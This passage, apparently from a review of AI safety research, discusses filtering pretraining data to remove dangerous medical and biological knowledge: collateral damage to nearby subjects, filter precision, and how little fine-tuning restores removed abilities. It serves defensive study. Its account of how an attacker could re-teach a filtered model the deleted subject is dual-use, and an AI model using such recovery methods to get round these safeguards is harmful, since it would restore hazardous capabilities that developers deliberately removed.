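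In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much removing medical text harms performance on other subjects. The table shows their results for models with about one billion parameters, after each filter had removed 20% of the tokens. Each figure is the increase in loss over an unfiltered model on the correct answers to test questions, so higher means more damage.

| Filter | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
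|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

Both filters damaged biology about a third as much as medicine, and general knowledge 2% to 4% as much. In this comparison, the token filter looks stronger but not more precise. But when Rathi and Radford tested many filter strengths, they found that token filtering did less damage to biology for the same damage to medical prediction.

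Both filtered models needed little further training to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text, and the token-filtered model needed 230,000. Glarou and Jaggi raised the amount needed to about two million tokens by combining document filtering with occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which improves prediction, without learning enough facts to answer exam questions.

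### Which subjects a developer can delete cheaply

How much useful ability a model loses when text is deleted depends mostly on which other tasks require that text. Few everyday tasks require detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so *Deep Ignorance* could remove it without a visible loss on general tests. In MedSafetyWorld, harmless questions about side effects required the same facts as the harmful ones, so no filter could preserve both the model's safety and its medical knowledge.

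The subject must also be easy to recognise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it deleted were targets, and it removed over 8% of the training data. A developer with plenty of replacement text can tolerate such mistakes. But they will mostly affect neighbouring subjects, because a filter for dangerous biology is much more likely to delete a harmless biology paper than a recipe. The average score on general tests can therefore stay level while the model gets worse at biology, so the neighbouring subject needs its own test.

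For some biological models, the line between data to keep and data to remove is unusually clear. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants), and that the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. A database can list these by organism, whereas a web page about a virus may discuss vaccines, history or computer security. How well such filtering works in biological models is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from language models.

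A third difficulty is that the remaining text may still help a model learn the deleted subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues formally that even if a developer deletes every harmful example, the safe data can still help a model learn the harmful task, and the deletion alone doesn't determine how quickly an attacker could teach the model that task. Deletion is therefore better suited to subjects that depend on obscure measurements than to subjects a capable model could work out from a textbook, and larger models may be able to work out more.

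*Deep Ignorance* found that deleting training text is poorly suited to preventing general habits such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

A developer can limit the effect of lost abilities after deletion by making two models. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, such as medical researchers. The developer could make the second model by training the first one further on the deleted text, instead of pretraining it from scratch. This arrangement works only while the developer controls access to the second model.

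Rewriting could be most useful for documents that mix a dangerous detail with valuable information. Token removal already keeps the rest of such a document, but it leaves gaps in the text. A language model could instead remove the detail and rewrite the surrounding passage so that it stays readable. None of these studies tested a rewriter told to omit a specified set of facts and preserve all the others. MedSafetyWorld would be a good test, because its creators know every link between a compound and an outcome and could check exactly which ones remain after rewriting.
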